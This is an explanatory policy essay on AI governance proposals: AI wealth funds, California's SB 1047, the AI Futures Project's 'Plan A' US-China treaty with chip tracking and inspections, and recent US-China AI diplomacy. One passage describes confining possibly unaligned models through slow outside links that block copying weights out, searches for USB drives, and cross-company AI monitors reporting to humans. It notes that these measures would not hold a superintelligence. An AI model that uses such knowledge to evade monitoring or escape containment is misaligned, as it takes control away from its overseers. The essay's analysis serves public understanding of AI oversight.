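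Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a much larger scheme. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, puts the yearly payment at more than $1,000 per person, again at 5%. Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI companies. In a June survey that Schena (2026) describes, about seven in ten Americans agreed that the government should require companies to hand over that much stock. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, and his administration has already bought into Intel and IBM. However, Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for doing this with AI companies.

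A large fund would give the government a reason to regulate gently. If a safety rule delayed a new model and AI shares fell by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and each American's payment would drop by about $100 a year. Voters would notice the smaller payment sooner than they would notice that the rule had prevented a disaster. Salvaggio makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's version, which would tie social programmes to the industry's success. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would have less of this problem, but it would also gain less if a few AI companies made most of the money.

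The fund would give people an income, but it wouldn't restore the bargaining power they lose when nobody needs their work. Politicians could cut that income, as Alaska's governor did with the state's oil dividend. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all proposals of this kind for a related reason. Its *Welcome to the Machine* describes schemes to control AI as tools for controlling society.

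### The California bill OpenAI opposed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the most advanced models, incident reports, safety procedures before release and protection for whistleblowers. It also included a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI's 2026 paper calls for audits, incident reporting and wider access to AI, but OpenAI had opposed the bill and, according to Salvaggio, lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did.

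OpenAI argued at the time that SB 1047 threatened AI's growth and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, as Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* reports. The company prefers national rules, and its *Public policy agenda* supports overriding state laws on the most serious risks once "a comprehensive federal framework" is in place. Salvaggio accepts that a sympathetic reader could attribute OpenAI's opposition to this preference or to objections to the bill's details. The bill would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, which none of OpenAI's 20 ideas would do, so a company could sincerely support audits and still have opposed SB 1047.

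The preference for federal law is reasonable, since a model released in California is immediately available in Ohio. But Congress had passed no such framework when Newsom vetoed the bill, so the veto left Californians with neither the state law nor a federal one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of one proposed federal framework, warns of the same gap on a national scale. Congress can override state laws immediately, but the new federal rules depend on tests and definitions that nobody has written yet. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state law in force until the federal rule that replaces it takes effect.

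### Plan A's four principles

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its recommendation Plan A and presents it as a story that runs year by year. In the story, the American government makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they plausibly would, which includes trying to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself, gives a long account of it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The plan rests on four principles:

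- Buy time. The two governments set a limit on how capable AI may become, and raise it together as researchers learn to handle each generation.
- Make research open. If companies publish their methods, none of them can hide a dangerous breakthrough, and no government can secretly train a model to be loyal to it.
- Spread capability. Existing companies in both countries go on building and selling AI, and people everywhere can use it. Other countries receive data centres and a share of the wealth.
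- Keep progress reversible. Each side's newest computers stand where the other side could reach them. If one government broke the agreement, it would risk losing the advantage it hoped to gain.

Governments would set the limit, so the companies would not need an agreement with each other that US antitrust law may forbid.

### Tracking the chips

Neither government would have to trust the other. Each would check where the other's AI chips are and what they are doing:

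1. Both countries order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure. Only a few companies can design or make these chips.
2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of them.
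3. They move the chips to licensed data centres and fit equipment that shows what kind of work is going on inside. Engineers would need one or two years to get this equipment ready.
4. Each side's auditors visit the other's data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. For a $10 billion site, the addition would be $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with almost everything else the plan requires.

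Somebody still has to interpret the results. If a count comes up 2,000 chips short, the cause might be a clerical error or a secret project. A false accusation could end the agreement, but so could keeping quiet about a real violation. Members of nuclear weapons treaties face the same problem and set up commissions to argue about such cases in private.

### Why 2040?

The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. In Plan A, the United States and China reach their deal in the late 2020s and start raising the limit in the early 2030s. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

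Nobody would know yet whether these systems were aligned, so the plan relies on confining them. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search visitors for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan at first stops short of building one. If the alignment work succeeds, superintelligence follows in about 2040.

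A longer delay would be safer if the agreement could last, but the plan's supporters doubt it could. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran about two years after it took effect. Russia suspended the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a model that needs an enormous data centre today may eventually need only a university's computers, which inspectors could not find.

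The 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss set another limit. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that all of a country's present chips could build a dangerous AI in one year. Working alone, the hidden 1.5% would need 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. But if better methods make each chip *g* times as productive every year, the secret project finishes after *t* years, where

0.015 × (*g*^*t* − 1) ÷ ln *g* = 1

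| Yearly improvement in methods | Time the hidden chips need |
|---|---|
| None | 67 years |
| 20% (*g* = 1.2) | 14 years |
| 100% (*g* = 2) | Under 6 years |

The AI Futures Project's own estimate is more than ten years. The calculation shows how much that depends on holding back new methods, which the plan tries to do. Open research makes this harder because people working on a secret project can read what everyone else publishes. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* defends openness by arguing that people could identify frightening developments and stop them.

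One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to ban researchers from sharing new methods, fearing that someone would otherwise discover one that runs on modest hardware. The reply was that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader answered that about 90% of progress in methods depends on having large amounts of computing power. If that is right, limits on chips would also slow the discovery of new methods, and the ban would add much less.

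### Would either government agree?

China has some reason to accept. Because it is behind, a deal that holds both countries to the same limit would suit it, and its leaders may also fear losing control of AI. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that what appeals to China makes the deal hard for Washington to accept. The plan gives China access to American methods and time to catch up, the two things Washington is least likely to concede. If the deal kept America's lead instead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold China down, and inspectors counting chips could not resolve that dispute.

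The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This supports Friedman. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while competing bitterly, but their arsenals were roughly equal by the 1970s, so neither had to give up a lead. Plan A's supporters expect several alarming incidents to change minds. They may, but the incidents would have to frighten both governments at about the same time.

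China might also sign and cheat. The AI Futures Project gives a secret programme less than a 10% chance of success in its scenario, because the programme would have to stay hidden and advance quickly enough with few chips, and it concludes that cheating would not be worth the trouble. A reader objected that China could benefit from slowing America down even if the secret programme failed. However, China's open programme would be under the same limit, so China would gain little from America's delay unless it expected to do better than America once the agreement ended.

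Some critics want a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a complete draft treaty that would forbid superintelligence until someone can build it safely, with no target date. *AI 2040* sketches an alternative called Plan S, which could gain more than 25 years, and concedes that it "might even be better than Plan A". The choice depends largely on how hard alignment is. Plan A gives researchers enough time if they can solve alignment in ten years with the help of very capable AI, but otherwise it just delays the same danger by a decade.

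### The cost of waiting

A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that slowing AI would delay useful inventions for no reason if the danger turned out to be imaginary. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million preventable deaths. With roughly eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points.

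People who take the danger seriously usually hope for a much larger reduction than 0.75 points, while people who think the danger is close to zero will find even that too much to expect. The estimate also leaves out the plan's claim that AI at the level of human experts would bring most of the benefits anyway, including cures for cancer by about 2035. In the story, each American receives a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Those sums depend on the economy more than doubling within a year, which no large economy has come close to, so they are weak evidence that waiting would sacrifice little.

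### Power in two capitals

Under Plan A, two governments would decide which data centres may operate and how capable anyone's AI may be. Other countries would follow the rules but have little real say in them. An administration could use its licences to punish a company it disliked. In 2026, US officials already made Anthropic suspend two models and OpenAI delay one, with few published rules for such decisions.

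Open research and inspectors from a rival power would make some abuses harder. A president who wanted an army of secretly loyal AI systems, for example, would have to hide it from Chinese auditors. But those auditors have no reason to protect the rights of American companies or voters, and Chinese citizens could expect even less protection from the arrangement.

In the plan's last step, in about 2040, the governments would give aligned AI control over nuclear weapons and similar powers. Presidents and party leaders would still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse to take part in a coup, which would remove the danger of a dictator with perfectly obedient machines. This step is hard to reconcile with the principle of keeping progress reversible, because people who later wanted those powers back would need the AI's consent.

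### What has to come first

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, offers a way to choose between institutions without fully accepting either plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the past century's inventions and crises packed into ten years, so that the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours. They would still leave many problems until capable AI can help. They would prioritize institutions that are needed before then, are slow to build, or can win agreement only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

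Chip tracking clearly can't wait, because factories and inspectors take time to set up and the equipment is useful only if it is in place before a secret project starts. Ownership of the wealth fund also needs to be settled early, because OpenAI's investors might give up 5% of an uncertain fortune today but would probably fight to keep 5% of most of the world's economy. Exact tax rates, and most rules about when an AI-assisted invention is obvious, can wait and would probably benefit from better advice. OpenAI presents all 20 ideas on its list as about equally urgent.

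### If adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there will be a sudden jump to prepare for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they separate the invention of AI methods from the slower work of building products, persuading organisations to use them and changing how those organisations operate. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine. Hospitals and banks face similar work with AI, and mistakes there can have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the changes to take decades. They recommend making society better at absorbing shocks, and they oppose tight control over who may build AI because such control would concentrate power.

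On this view, Plan A is unnecessary and possibly harmful, while several of OpenAI's ideas, such as incident reporting, make sense as ordinary policy. The argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which can adopt their own models immediately. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could rise quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy has barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten expert persuaders in experiments with written conversations. Those experiments did not test whether people would act against their own interests, but they make the prediction look less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

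### Institutions that revise themselves

Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues for institutions that can revise themselves. This appeals to anyone who can't tell whether Forethought or Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because such institutions can start without an accurate forecast.

A law can be written to expire unless legislators renew it, or to change automatically when a measurement passes a set level. Under one of OpenAI's 20 ideas, cash payments, training and wage insurance would expand automatically once disruption from AI exceeded a defined threshold. If Congress set the threshold at, say, an unemployment rate of 7%, help would expand without another vote. But the unemployment rate doesn't count people who keep their jobs at much lower pay, so somebody would have to review the measurement as well as the payments.

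Rules that are easy to change also give lobbyists more chances to change them. The EU revised its AI Act within two years, and companies used the revision to ask for delay. Flexibility is a particular problem for a treaty, since neither country will give up an advantage for a promise that the other can rewrite next year. Plan A partly avoids this by keeping the inspections fixed. Only the limit on capability can change, and only when both sides raise it together.

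### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few questions about the world, and evidence could in principle settle them.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI reach superintelligence within a few years by speeding up its own development? | Governments must prepare now or slow it down | They have time to adjust ordinary laws |
| Can researchers solve alignment in about ten years? | Plan A's delay may be long enough | Only a longer ban would help |
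| Does dangerous AI need very large numbers of chips? | Inspectors can find most of the danger | A small hidden project could succeed |
| Can governments check each other for a decade? | A joint limit could hold | Each country has to rely on its own defences |

The first question has the most evidence. Leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and METR found that progress sped up in 2026. That makes a very slow timetable harder to believe, but it doesn't show that AI can do the parts of research that call for judgement. There is little evidence on alignment, because nobody has had a superintelligence to test. The third question may be the most dangerous to get wrong, since a single published discovery could change the answer after governments had built a treaty around chips.

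### What governments have done

Neither Sanders's fund nor Altman's offer of a stake has become law. Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterms, which may help Sanders, but Trump could veto a bill that takes half of every AI company.

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at several meetings this year. In September they set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, and what both governments called a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Wu (2026) wrote in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in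 Shenzhen on 19 November, the US side announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

The channel could be valuable. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's power grid, a quick call might prevent retaliation. But neither the channel nor the promise about military decisions requires either country to disclose where its chips are, let alone admit inspectors. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

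American chip policy is moving away from Plan A for now. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Licensing and tracking sales gives US officials some of the skills that Plan A would need, but the policy also encourages China to make its own chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it is allowed to buy, while it tries to make its own. The more it succeeds, the less US officials can learn from sales records about what chips China has, and the more any agreement will depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

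Plan A would need such an agreement to last more than a decade. The two governments' current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the truce among the results of the governments' earlier meetings.
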